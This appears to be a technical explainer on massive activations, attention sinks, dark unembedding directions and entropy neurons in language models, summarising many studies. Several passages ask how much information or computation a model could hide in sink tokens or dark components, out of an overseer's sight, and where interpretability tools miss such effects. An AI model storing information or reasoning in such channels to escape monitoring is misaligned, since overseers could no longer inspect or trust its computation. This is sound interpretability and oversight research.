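The feed-forward amplifier produces massive activations efficiently, but they can also form without it. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different kinds of blocks and measured the largest activation in each. It was 3,818 with the standard design, 688 when the feed-forward block was a single linear layer, and 637 with attention blocks only. In the last two cases, the spike built up gradually over many layers.

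After the step-up, the middle blocks add amounts to these coordinates that are typically a hundred to a thousand times smaller than the spike, so the spike stays nearly constant. Near the end, one or a few step-down blocks cancel it by writing values of similar size and opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, this happens in block 62 of 64.

In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that spikes begin in only one layer. In Qwen3-4B this is layer 7, where the RMSNorm before the feed-forward block amplifies the first token much more than the others. The feed-forward block then produces most of the increase. This fits the formula above, which includes the RMSNorm gains. But the single-layer claim is too strong as a general rule, because Sun and colleagues found step-up blocks in two layers of Qwen2.5 7B, and Cancedda found the same in Llama 2 70B.

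### Why the first token triggers it

Sun and colleagues placed every token in the vocabulary at the first position of a text and found that between 98.4% and 99.9% spiked, depending on the model. In Llama 2 7B, only 113 of 32,000 tokens did not spike. The exceptions were mainly rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed since the start of training. The same tokens rarely spiked at later positions, so position matters far more than meaning.

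The reason is that the first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so every head gives it an attention weight of exactly 1 on itself. The attention block then reduces to multiplication by one fixed matrix:

attention output = (sum over heads of W_O W_V) x

At the first position, the same linear map produces the output for every text, so training can shape that map to turn almost any token towards s. At later positions, the output also depends on the other tokens and on how the heads divide their attention among them.

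Full stops and line breaks can reach the trigger direction in a similar way. Their embeddings are unusually large after normalisation in early layers because they align closely with the RMSNorm gains. Many heads then make each of these tokens attend mostly to itself, as if nothing came before it, and the same fixed map applies.

### What RMSNorm does to a token with a spike

Each block reads the spike only after RMSNorm has rescaled the vector to length √d. Suppose the vector has 4,096 coordinates, with one at 2,000 and the rest near 1. Its length is √(2,000² + 4,095), or about 2,001. To bring that down to √4,096 = 64, RMSNorm multiplies every coordinate by 64/2,001, or about 0.032. This reduces the spike to about 64 and the other coordinates to about 0.03.

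| Large coordinate before RMSNorm | Large coordinate after | Each other coordinate after | Share of squared length in the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 99.98% |
| 100 | 53.9 | 0.54 | 29% |
| 2,000 | 64.0 | 0.032 | 0.10% |
| 4,000 | 64.0 | 0.016 | 0.03% |

With a spike of 2,000 in one coordinate, two tokens with nothing else in common would have a cosine similarity of 0.999. Real spikes use several coordinates, but these keep nearly fixed proportions, so the vectors still point in almost the same direction. Sun and colleagues found that the vectors of different spike tokens differed before the step-up block and were nearly identical after it. Shi and colleagues found the same convergence across different texts in Qwen3-4B, where the direction also stayed stable through the later layers.

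While a token has a spike, it can therefore carry little other information to the components that read it. The spike's size can't carry a message either, because doubling it from 2,000 to 4,000 barely changes the large coordinate after normalisation. Massive activations could hide much less information than their size suggests, because most of their magnitude is constant.

This limit has two exceptions. A block with very large weights on the small coordinates could still recover some of the information they hold. The spike also shrinks those coordinates only in the normalised copy that each block reads, so they return to ordinary size once the step-down blocks cancel the spike. A delimiter in the middle of a text could in principle carry information through the middle layers for blocks near the end of the network to read. This would be pointless at BOS, because no text comes before it. Qwen3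 does not add a BOS token, so the spike falls on the first real token of the prompt. Later tokens would have to get most of the information they need from that token before the spike begins.

### Why the middle layers leave the spike in place

Every later block could in principle write a value that cancels the spike, but most don't. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues suggest that they can't see it well enough to correct it. They studied four models with 135 million to 2.56 billion parameters and scored how weakly each weight matrix responds to a coordinate:

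score = 1/(1 + r)

where r is the matrix's squared response to that coordinate, divided by its average squared response over all coordinates. An average coordinate scores 0.5 and one that the matrix ignores completely scores 1.

The value matrices, which determine what attention heads copy, responded more weakly to almost every massive coordinate than to almost any other coordinate. The query matrices and the matrices that read into the feed-forward blocks did the same. The matrices that write to the stream were no weaker on these coordinates, so blocks kept adding to coordinates they hardly read. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call this read-blindness.

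The name overstates the effect. The typical score for value matrices was 0.70 to 0.78, so r was 0.43 to 0.28. The square root of r gives the relative strength of the response, which was still 53 to 65% of that for an average coordinate, even though each coordinate's score came from the layer that responded to it most weakly. In the feed-forward blocks, the response was 72 to 83% as strong as average. Some blocks must also detect the spike, because otherwise the step-down blocks could not cancel it. RMSNorm prevents them from reading the spike's exact size, so cancellation by a fixed amount presumably works because the size hardly varies between texts.

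Read-blindness also differs from darkness because it concerns the matrices inside the blocks, not W_U. A coordinate that the blocks ignored completely would be closer to inert than a dark one, but if it were massive it would still have an effect, because its size shrinks everything else in the vector. The key matrices, which help determine how much attention a token receives, responded almost normally to massive coordinates. This fits the role of spike tokens as attention sinks, although models can have sinks without spikes.

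Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tried to prevent matrices from responding weakly to spikes. They trained models with either the value matrix or the feed-forward input matrices frozen so that they responded equally to every direction. Spikes still formed, and the other matrices still responded weakly to them. Freezing the value matrix reduced the largest activation only from about 2,270 to 2,080, while freezing the feed-forward input matrices reduced it to 681. Freezing also stops a matrix from learning, which may account for part of that drop.

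### How spikes grow during training

McClendon and colleagues tracked massive activations through training in their own small models and in the public Pythia checkpoints. Chance largely determines which coordinates become massive. In three training runs of Pythia-410M that differed only in random seed, the top three coordinates did not overlap. An auditor therefore can't assume that the coordinates found in one model will also be massive in another, even if the two have the same design and training data.

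The dominant coordinates emerge early in a training run. In Pythia-410M, the three coordinates that ended up largest were already the top three by about step 4,000 of 143,000. Between steps 16,000 and 143,000, their share of the squared length of the sink token's vector rose from 55% to 99%. So the collapse under RMSNorm is much milder early in training, when the token can still carry other information.

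The common measure of a spike, its ratio to the median coordinate, can be misleading. In one layer of a 51-million-parameter model, the ratio kept rising after the spike had begun to shrink, because the median was falling faster.

How large the activations grow depends heavily on weight decay, a standard part of training that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The largest activation was 3,818 with weight decay and 12,275 without. The model trained without it also predicted text slightly worse. McClendon and colleagues varied the strength of the decay, δ, and found that the peak size of the spike was roughly proportional to 1/√δ.

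They explain this as a balance. Training pushes up the weights that write the spike, while decay pulls them down in proportion to their size, and so roughly in proportion to the spike's size m. If the upward push weakens as the spike grows, as a/m for some constant a, the two forces balance when

a/m = δm, so m = √(a/δ)

Quadrupling the decay would then halve the peak. The researchers chose the form a/m because it fits the measured peaks, so the fit does not independently confirm the explanation. The balance also does not explain why, at the standard setting, the spike shrank after its peak while the weights that write it continued to grow. McClendon and colleagues could not explain this either.

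A large spike may also stabilise training. McClendon and colleagues build on Chen and colleagues (2026), who noted that a token that many others attend to receives gradients from all of them. RMSNorm divides the gradient passing back through it by the size of the token's vector, so a large vector limits the total. When McClendon and colleagues removed single large coordinates, the gradient changed as this predicts. It depended on the size of the whole vector, to which several coordinates contributed, including the largest.

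In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) propose that massive activations also help a model withstand small disturbances to its token embeddings. They found that the rise of massive activations during pretraining closely tracks this robustness. They argue that massive activations push a network's internal states away from the points where its nonlinear functions change behaviour. The timing alone does not show that massive activations cause the robustness.

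Mukhopadhyay and colleagues traced the coordinates that later became massive back through a training run. The feed-forward blocks already responded weakly to these coordinates by step 2,300, while the amplifier stood out only by step 4,500. Weak reading could therefore help determine where spikes form, though the researchers point out that appearing first does not make it the cause.

None of this explains why spikes occupy single coordinates. A transformer would compute the same function if someone rotated its residual stream and adjusted every weight matrix to match, so no coordinate should be special. McClendon and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Elhage, Lasenby and Olah that traced the asymmetry to Adam, the optimiser family most developers use to train language models. Adam divides the update to each weight by a running estimate of that weight's gradient size, so it treats each coordinate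 separately.

McClendon and colleagues' measurements support this. In Pythia, the raw gradient was far too weak to stop weight decay from shrinking the large coordinates, but it was strong enough after Adam rescaled it. Park and colleagues (2025) also trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model with an optimiser chosen to avoid favouring single coordinates, and the model did not develop the usual outliers.

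The dark subspace does not depend on the choice of coordinates in this way. Rotating the stream would rotate the singular directions of W_U with it and leave the singular values unchanged. A different optimiser might therefore prevent spikes in single coordinates but still produce an unembedding with many weakly read directions.

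## What attention sinks do and whether models need them

The tokens that carry massive activations are usually attention sinks as well. Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues named attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), while trying to run language models on endless text by keeping only recent tokens in memory. Prediction quality collapsed once the first few tokens dropped out of memory. Keeping four of them fixed the problem, although those tokens contain almost no information about the text.

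In Llama 2, much of the dark signal sits at an attention sink token. The signal is a poor place to hide anything if it only helps switch attention heads off, but an overseer should worry about it if models also store information about the text there.

### How a head uses a sink to do almost nothing

An attention head compares the current token's query vector q with the key vector k_j of each token j up to and including the current one. It turns the resulting scores s_j into weights α_j with a softmax, then adds up the tokens' value vectors v_j in those proportions:

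s_j = q·k_j / √d_head

α_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_i exp(s_i)

output = W_O Σ_j α_j v_j

Exponentials are always positive and the weights sum to one, so the head cannot ignore every token.

Suppose a head copies information from an earlier mention of a name. Three ordinary tokens A, B and C would write (3, 1), (1, −2) and (2, 4) to the residual stream if they received all the attention. If none of them matches the name, all three score 0 and the head writes the average of their three vectors, (2, 1), which is noise. Now suppose the context also has a BOS token that always scores 5 and would write only (0.1, 0).

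| Situation | Weight on BOS | Weight on the others | Head writes | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No match, no sink | – | 33% each | (2, 1) | 2.24 |
| No match, with sink | 98% | 0.7% each | (0.14, 0.02) | 0.14 |
| C matches with score 9, with sink | 2% | 98% on C | (1.97, 3.93) | 4.39 |

The sink removes about 94% of the noise and barely weakens the head when a match appears. It acts as a threshold, because a token has little influence unless its score gets close to 5.

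*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a real head in Gemma 7B that behaves like this. The head attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe and to BOS otherwise, which the paper describes as an if-else statement.

### How a near-constant key wins attention

An attention score depends on the lengths of the query and the key and on the angle between them. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that in Llama 3 8B the first token's keys are much shorter than other tokens' keys. The first token still receives high attention because its keys point in nearly the same direction as the queries.

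This is possible because RMSNorm turns a token with a massive activation into almost the same vector in every text, so its key hardly changes either. Sun and colleagues found that these keys usually occupy only one or two dimensions of a head's key space. Training can therefore give every query in a head a component along that fixed direction. Ordinary keys vary with the text, so no single query direction matches them all. No sink forms in heads whose queries lie closer to the ordinary keys.

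Gu and colleagues compare the first key to a bias, a constant that the head adds to one position's score. They count a head as having a sink if it gives the first token more than 30% of its attention on average, and call the share of such heads the sink rate. In Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, the sink rate was between 92% and 99% with ordinary text and between 75% and 91% with random tokens. It fell to zero when the input was a single repeated token. In these models, all copies of the token have identical hidden states, so they all develop massive activations and the heads divide their attention among them.

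A token other than the first can become the sink. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) describes models trained with a fixed mask token at a chosen position. The mask token became the sink when it was near the start, but when it came after about the sixteenth position, the first token was the sink again.

### Why the copied value should be small

A head that attends mostly to a sink still writes the sink's value to the stream. If that value were large, the head would add the same vector at nearly every position, which would shift the logits or disturb later blocks. The value matrix limits this by responding weakly to the spike, as Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found for most massive coordinates. The darkness of the BOS vector is not enough, because a head's value and output matrices can turn a dark vector into a visible one. In Llama 3 8B, the first token's values are much shorter than those of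 other tokens. In Gemma's apostrophe head, BOS has the smallest value and the apostrophe has the largest.

A small sink value can still be useful. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that sink values point against the values of other tokens, and argues that the sink values cancel some of the noise from weak attention. In the example above, the three ordinary tokens still write (0.04, 0.02) when BOS receives 98% of the attention. A sink value of about (−0.04, −0.02) would cancel this, whereas the example's (0.1, 0) adds to it.

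Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, studied a robot-control model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Its BOS token receives a lot of attention and has a small value that hardly varies between inputs. Setting this value to zero raised the robot's success rate by 13.2 percentage points in one run and 6.0 in another. So the sink's value may help some models and slightly hurt others.

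### Sinks without spikes

Researchers disagree about why models have attention sinks. Some think sinks and massive activations are by-products of how developers build and train transformers, while others think they do something the model needs. Much of the dispute comes from treating sinks and massive activations as one phenomenon.

Sun and colleagues separated them by training Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, changing one part of the design at a time. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the NLL, so lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

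| Design | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: normalise each block's input (pre-norm) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Also normalise each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, but in attention normalise only queries and keys on the input side (QKNorm) | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Replace normalisation with a bounded function applied to each coordinate | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
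| Shrink heads from 128 dimensions to 8 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| Train only on predictions from position 1,024 onwards | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The QKNorm model has almost as many sinks as the standard one and predicts no worse, yet its largest activation is about forty times smaller. Spikes are therefore only one way for a model to form sinks. The last row shows the opposite case, with a spike ten times the usual size and far fewer sinks.

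Head size strongly affects the sink rate, which rose steadily from 4.1% to 46.0% as heads grew from 8 to 128 dimensions. Larger heads also increase the model's total attention capacity, but the pattern held when Sun and colleagues kept that total fixed by using fewer heads. They explain that a larger head has more room to separate the sink's key from the others.

A model trained with spikes may still depend on them. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, took three trained models and held their three most massive coordinates at zero or at a typical value throughout the network:

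| Model | Attention to BOS before | Attention to BOS after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 67.5% | 4.9% |
| GPT-2 Small | 54.7% | 55.0% |
| Pythia-410M | 64.0% | 71.3% |

The spike clearly causes the sink in Llama, but the sink in GPT-2 and Pythia relies on something else. Clamping the spike's coordinates still raised the loss in all three models, from between 3.2 and 3.8 to between 8.3 and 14.1, while clamping random coordinates raised it by at most 0.18. The damage in GPT-2 and Pythia can't come from a lost sink, so these coordinates must have other uses. The intervention is blunt because it changes every token at every layer, and Li tested it on only eight sequences.

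Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, argues that spikes are more than a by-product. To test the theory that they arise because the residual stream has to hold both intermediate work and the final output, Vemula split it into two streams, one that blocks can freely edit and one that they can only add to. The unembedding read only the second. Under this theory, the second stream should have had no outliers, but one appeared there in models with 160 million and 290 million parameters. It was about three times as large at the first token as on average.

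This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the outlier in the answer stream may simply come from the scratch stream. The answer stream receives copies of the scratch stream through a matrix that starts training as the identity, and in both models the outlier occupies the same coordinate in the two streams. In the 290-million-parameter standard model, the outlier was also no larger at the first token than elsewhere, which makes it closer to a rogue dimension than to a massive activation. Normalising queries and keys shrank the outliers without increasing perplexity, which is evidence against the idea that models need them.

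### The case that sinks do something useful

The case for sinks themselves is stronger. Besides the apostrophe head, *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) cites a head in Llama 2 7B that Guo and colleagues described in 2024. This head attends to varied tokens in computer code but almost entirely to the first token in Wikipedia articles, so the sink switches the head off on text where it isn't useful.

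Ran-Milo also proved that a simple task of this kind requires a sink. Each sequence contains a BOS token, one trigger token, and other tokens with random content. The model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding BOS, at the trigger and zero everywhere else.

The proof starts from the positions where the output must be zero. Softmax weights sum to one, so the values the head copies at those positions must be close to zero. If the head put much weight on ordinary tokens there, its value matrix would have to erase their content, leaving nothing to average at the trigger. BOS is the only token with no content to preserve, so as the permitted error shrinks, a single-layer softmax model must give BOS nearly all the weight at every position except the trigger.

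ReLU attention replaces negative scores with zero and does not force the weights to sum to one, so it can solve the same task while giving BOS no weight. Small trained models behaved as the theorems predict. For networks with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that some layer has a sink at some position. It applies to one artificial task, does not establish how much of language modelling resembles that task, and does not cover massive activations.

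Barbero and colleagues propose that sinks serve a broader purpose, which is to limit how much a deep network mixes information between tokens. Each attention layer does some mixing, and too much of it makes the tokens' vectors hard to tell apart. Suppose every token's vector is a shared part m plus an individual part, and the individual parts average to zero. A layer that spreads its attention evenly and copies vectors unchanged adds m to every token, which doubles the shared part and leaves the individual parts as they were. After 32 such layers, the shared part has grown by a factor of 2³², or about 4 billion. If 90% of the attention goes to a sink with a value of zero, each layer adds only a tenth of the shared part, which then grows by a factor of 1.1³², or about 21, over 32 layers. Real networks don't mix this crudely, but the direction of the effect is the same.

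Barbero and colleagues tested the idea by changing a single word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best". The change spread to other tokens' vectors much more when they removed BOS. This doesn't prove that sinks developed during training to limit mixing, because removing a token the model relies on could also disrupt the model in other ways. But Li's experiment also supports the idea. When the sink in Llama 3 8B disappeared, a measure of how strongly attention can amplify differences between tokens rose from 1.4 to 7.4.

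The theory also predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. Barbero and colleagues report support for both, and found that in Llama 3.1 405B almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt goes to BOS. Sun and colleagues' results fit the length prediction less well. The sink rate stayed at about 46% when they raised the maximum training length from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, and training only on predictions with long contexts nearly eliminated sinks in one model. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads focus on nearby words when distant text isn't useful.

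### Giving heads another way to switch off

If models need sinks only because softmax has no off switch, adding one should make sinks disappear. Qiu and colleagues did this in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025). Their gate multiplies a head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token:

gated output = (Σ_j α_j v_j) ⊙ sigmoid(W_g x)

Here x is the current token's normalised residual vector and W_g is a learned matrix. A gate of 0.05 would shrink the noise in the earlier example from (2, 1) to (0.1, 0.05) without any sink.

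Models trained this way on 3.5 trillion tokens had no attention sink. In a 15-billion-parameter model, the gate cut attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% and the largest activation from about 1,053 to 94, according to figures quoted in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026). Gating only the values cut the largest activation to 125 but left 29.7% of the attention on the first token, which again shows that activation spikes and attention sinks are separable.

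Sun and colleagues found that the gate has to respond to the text to reduce sinks. With a gate that depended on the current hidden state, the sink rate fell to 4.5% and perplexity was 10.0. With a gate fixed after training, the sink rate stayed at 42.2%. Gu and colleagues trained models of up to 1 billion parameters with sigmoid attention, which scores each token separately without making the weights sum to one. These models developed no sinks.

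The two views are therefore closer than they seem. Heads need a way to write almost nothing when there is nothing relevant to copy, and in ordinary softmax attention the sink lets them do this. Changing the attention mechanism can make the sink unnecessary. Equal perplexity doesn't rule out that a model has lost some rarely used ability, but none of these experiments suggests that models need the sink itself.

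In their own comparison, from September 2026, Rizwan and colleagues could not settle whether the newer mechanisms still work in very long texts, because they trained models with only about a million parameters and tested them on at most 768 tokens. Adding a gate lowered average attention to the first token from 31.6% to 26.1%, but that drop is small compared with the variation across three runs of the ungated model, which ranged from 8.9% to 45.5%. The gates also stayed mostly open, with an average value of 0.69, compared with 0.12 in Qiu and colleagues' model.

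Rizwan and colleagues got a clearer result from a control experiment in which they trained the ungated model to predict only the final answer instead of every token. Attention to the first token fell to 4.9%, and the model retrieved facts about as well as before. This fits the off-switch account, because a head needs to switch off only where it must produce a useful output and has nothing to copy. It may also help explain why Sun and colleagues saw fewer sinks when they trained only on later positions.

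### How much a sink token could hide

The largest dark signal that Cancedda found in Llama 2 is in the vector of the BOS token, which is the same in every prompt, so the signal carries no information about the text.

The first token's vector can carry slightly more information in models without a BOS token. In Qwen3, the first token can be any of 151,936 vocabulary entries, so its vector can carry at most log₂ 151,936, or about 17 bits, all of which identify the token. Even these bits are hard to read once the spike dominates the vector.

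The attention a sink receives depends on the text. In the earlier example, BOS adds 0.098 to the first coordinate when nothing matches and 0.002 when C does. A later block could in principle use that difference to detect whether the head found a match. This channel would carry one number per head at each token. The head would compute that number from the current query and the other tokens' keys, so it would not be stored at the sink, and inspecting the vector at BOS would not reveal it. None of these experiments tested whether models use such a signal.

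Sink tokens may be able to carry more information than they normally do. In *BOS Summary*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) let BOS attend to the whole prompt at one layer and left the rest of the model unchanged. In each of four models, average accuracy on four image-and-text benchmarks rose by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points over ordinary step-by-step prompting. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) also reports gains from adding information to sink tokens.

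These gains suggest that later layers can use information placed at a sink, but the added information may not be what helped. Filling BOS with information also weakened the sink and moved attention back to the prompt, and Shi and colleagues improved scores by weakening sinks without adding any information. Either way, an ordinary model cannot put information from the prompt into BOS by itself, because its causal mask stops BOS from attending to the prompt.

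Sinks that form later in a text are a more plausible place to hide computation. Wong and colleagues found tokens in a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that behave normally up to layer 22 and then turn into sinks, so they have 22 layers in which to gather information from the preceding text. Their vectors then become at least ten times as long as an ordinary token's and point in nearly the same direction as BOS. If a token's original content survives at its usual length, it would make up about 1% of the squared length of a vector ten times as long. That is ten times the share that remained in the earlier RMSNorm example with a spike of 2,000.

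High attention is a poor guide to where such information might be. In the robot model, Zheng and colleagues studied two action tokens that earlier work had called sinks because they drew extra attention. Masking them changed the success rate by less than 4 percentage points, while replacing the values of two other action tokens with values from a different scene lowered it by 28.4 points. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) accordingly defines a sink by the mismatch between how much attention a token receives and how little it contributes.

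Attention to apparently idle words is also common outside sinks. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) found that 17.3% of Mistral 7B's non-sink attention went to function words at least 65 tokens back, and attributed this to keeping the softmax weights stable. Unlike BOS, these words come after other text and could carry information about it, as could the heavily attended dark tokens that Cancedda found mid-text in Llama 2. No one has yet measured how much their dark components vary with the preceding text.

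## How dark components change a model's confidence through normalisation

A dark component can change the output even if no later block reads it. It makes the residual vector longer, so the final RMSNorm shrinks the visible component that produces the logits, just as it shrinks the ordinary coordinates of a token with a massive activation. The ranking of the tokens stays the same, but their probabilities become more even, which lowers the model's confidence.

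### How an unread component shrinks the logits

Suppose the final residual vector has a visible component of length 3 and no dark component. After normalisation, the most likely token leads the only other plausible token by 3 logits, so softmax gives the most likely token a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻³), or about 95%.

Now suppose the last block adds a dark component of length 4, which W_U maps to zero. The two components are perpendicular, so the vector's new length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. RMSNorm rescales the vector to the same final length as before, so the visible component shrinks to 3/5 of its previous normalised length, and every logit shrinks by the same factor. The gap of 3 becomes 1.8, and the top token's probability falls to about 86%.

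In general, the logits shrink by the factor

‖h_visible‖ / √(‖h_visible‖² + ‖h_dark‖²) = 1/√(1 + r²)

where r is the U-dark ratio, the length of the dark component divided by the length of the visible one. Users can get the same effect with a model's temperature setting, which divides all the logits by a chosen number. In this example the dark component acts like a temperature of 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

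| Length of dark component | Total length | Logits shrink to | Gap | Favourite's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 100% | 3.00 | 95.3% |
| 1 | 3.16 | 95% | 2.85 | 94.5% |
| 2 | 3.61 | 83% | 2.50 | 92.4% |
| 4 | 5.00 | 60% | 1.80 | 85.8% |
| 8 | 8.54 | 35% | 1.05 | 74.1% |

A block can also make the model more confident by cancelling part of an existing dark component. For example, cutting the component's length from 4 to 2 raises the probability of the most likely token from 86% to 92%.

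Lower confidence is useful when the favourite may be wrong. Adding the dark component of length 4 raises the NLL from 0.05 to 0.15 if the favourite is right, but lowers it from 3.05 to 1.95 if the other token is right. The dark component therefore lowers the average NLL whenever the favourite is right less than about 91% of the time.

This mechanism can carry very little hidden information. The shrinkage depends on the length of the dark component but not its direction, so it conveys one number per token, whether the dark subspace has 12 directions or 205. That number also shows up in the output as a change in how spread out the probabilities are.

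### Neurons that write where the output hardly reads

A neuron is one hidden unit of a feed-forward block. When it fires, it adds a fixed vector, its output weights, to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. In 2023 Katz and Belinkov noticed neurons in GPT-2 models with unusually large output weights that hardly affected the logits, and speculated that they add a constant bias. Gurnee and colleagues found the same neurons independently and named them entropy neurons in 2024, because raising their activation changed the entropy of the prediction more than raising that of other neurons. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

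H = −Σ_t p_t log p_t

It is zero when one token has all the probability. In the example above, the dark component raises it from 0.19 to 0.41.

Stolfo and colleagues worked out how these neurons affect entropy. They started with the last feed-forward block of GPT-2 Small, because no later block processes what its neurons write. For each neuron, they computed the cosine similarity between its output weights w and the unembedding row of every token, then took the variance over the vocabulary. A low variance means the neuron moves all logits by similar amounts, which has little direct effect on the probabilities. They picked six neurons with low variance and large weights. The weights stayed large despite weight decay, which suggested the neurons did something useful.

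All six write almost entirely along directions that the unembedding hardly reads. Stolfo and colleagues call the space these directions span the effective null space, and measured how much of a neuron's output lies in it:

ρ = ‖V₀ᵀw‖ / ‖w‖

The columns of V₀ are the 12 weakest singular directions in GPT-2 Small and the weakest 1% in the other models, a stricter cutoff than Cancedda's 5%. A random vector in GPT-2 Small would have a ρ of about √(12/768), or 0.125.

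To find out whether the neurons work through normalisation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average over many texts and measured the absolute change in loss. They call this the total effect. They then repeated the replacement but made the final normalisation divide by the same number as before, which leaves only the direct effect on the logits. The share of the effect that passes through normalisation is

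1 − direct effect / total effect

In the worked example, removing the dark component would raise the favourite's probability from 86% back to 95%. If the divisor were held fixed, the probability would stay at 86%, so the share of the effect that comes through normalisation is 100%.

The total and direct effects of 100 randomly chosen neurons did not differ significantly on 25,600 tokens of web text. The two effects differed substantially for the six entropy neurons, and for some of these the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in all seven models they tested, but the share of the neurons' effect that passed through normalisation varied. It was about 80% in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, and 30 to 40% in Pythia and Gemma 2B. The researchers suspected that differences in architecture and training, including dropout, explained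 the variation, but they did not establish the cause.

Models also control their confidence without using the dark subspace. Stolfo and colleagues found a second group, token frequency neurons, which move a prediction towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens by directly changing the logits. In Pythia 410M, some of these neurons changed how far predictions were from those frequencies about as much as some entropy neurons did. A change in confidence therefore doesn't show that a dark component caused it.

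### When the neurons lower confidence

The strongest of the six neurons in GPT-2 Small is number 2378 in the last layer. When Stolfo and colleagues stopped its activation from rising above its average, the loss fell slightly on tokens the model predicted correctly and rose sharply on some that it confidently got wrong. In one text, GPT-2 confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron's activity reduced the loss. The strongest entropy neuron in Llama 2 7B shows the same pattern.

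The neuron also fires when GPT-2 copies from earlier text. Stolfo and colleagues repeated passages of 100 tokens, so the model could predict most of the second copy very confidently. Capping the neuron during the second copy reduced entropy by up to 70%. In ordinary web text with repeated six-token phrases, the reduction was at most 20%. Another entropy neuron fires strongly only at the start of a repetition, when it is less certain that the repetition will continue. For example, a second "Mr." after "Mr. Smith" might introduce someone else.

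To see what activates neuron 2378, Stolfo and colleagues switched off the attention heads that do the copying by forcing them to attend only to the first token, which acts as an attention sink. Switching off the strongest head reduced the neuron's average activation from about 9 to 4. When they instead replaced the head's output with its average output during copying, the activation fell only to about 8. This average no longer identifies the token being copied, so the neuron seems to respond mostly to copying itself.

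*Context Copying Modulation* (2025) examines whether entropy neurons help determine if a model copies from the text or uses stored knowledge. Kuleshova and colleagues report that it found a few of these neurons suppress copying. Shrinking all logits by the same factor can make a copied answer less likely when it is the model's top choice, but it can't make a different answer the top choice. If these neurons reverse the model's choice, they must also affect the logits directly.

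### Removing the normalisation

If entropy neurons work through normalisation, they should stop working in a model without it. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested this on GPT-2 models of four sizes. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, the older method that RMSNorm simplifies. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. They replaced the standard deviation with a fixed number, one normalisation step at a time, fine-tuning the model as they went. On a filtered set of texts, the finished models' loss was only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best version with LayerNorm.

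In GPT-2 Medium, the same three entropy neurons stood out before and after LayerNorm was removed. Fixing all three at their average values in the original model reduced entropy by more than 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the model without LayerNorm, it changed neither. The neurons' output weights still had the same signature, but their output now had almost no effect, because it reached the logits only through a fixed linear map that reads it very weakly.

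Fine-tuning may account for part of this. Baroni and colleagues also fine-tuned a copy of each model without removing LayerNorm, and the neurons became weaker there too. But the neurons still had a noticeable effect in those copies, whereas they had none in the models without LayerNorm.

It is less clear how much these neurons matter for a model's overall confidence. Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 Medium lowered the average entropy from 2.86 to 2.53. The calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, rose to 0.034 from what was probably 0.019. (The paper prints 0.0019, which lies outside its own confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020.) Two other results suggest that the neurons explain only part of this:

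- In the fine-tuned copy of GPT-2 Small, disabling the top three neurons brought entropy down to the level of the model without LayerNorm, but the losses still differed by about 0.06.
- GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm was slightly less confident than its fine-tuned copy, and disabling the top three neurons in the original XL had the opposite effect to the one in smaller models.

Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 Medium also shortened the first token's vector. Its length had reached about 3,600, but without LayerNorm it stayed between about 300 and 500. The share of heads that used the first token as an attention sink fell only from 55% to 45%, so most sinks survived without the oversized vector.

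Baroni and colleagues' results also reveal a source of error in direct logit attribution, a common interpretability method. This method estimates a component's effect by multiplying its output by W_U while treating the normalisation's divisor as fixed. For attention heads in GPT-2 Small, the average error was 49% of the average size of the true effect, and without LayerNorm it was zero. An overseer who relied on this method would miss almost all of what an entropy neuron does.

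In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether entropy neurons explain why a model's confidence changes when it is trained to follow instructions. They identified the neurons from their weights in Llama and Mistral models, found largely the same ones before and after this training, and concluded that the neurons cannot explain the change. But the same neurons could have a different effect after training if they fire more or less often, which a comparison of weights would miss.

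### Dictionary features that track entropy

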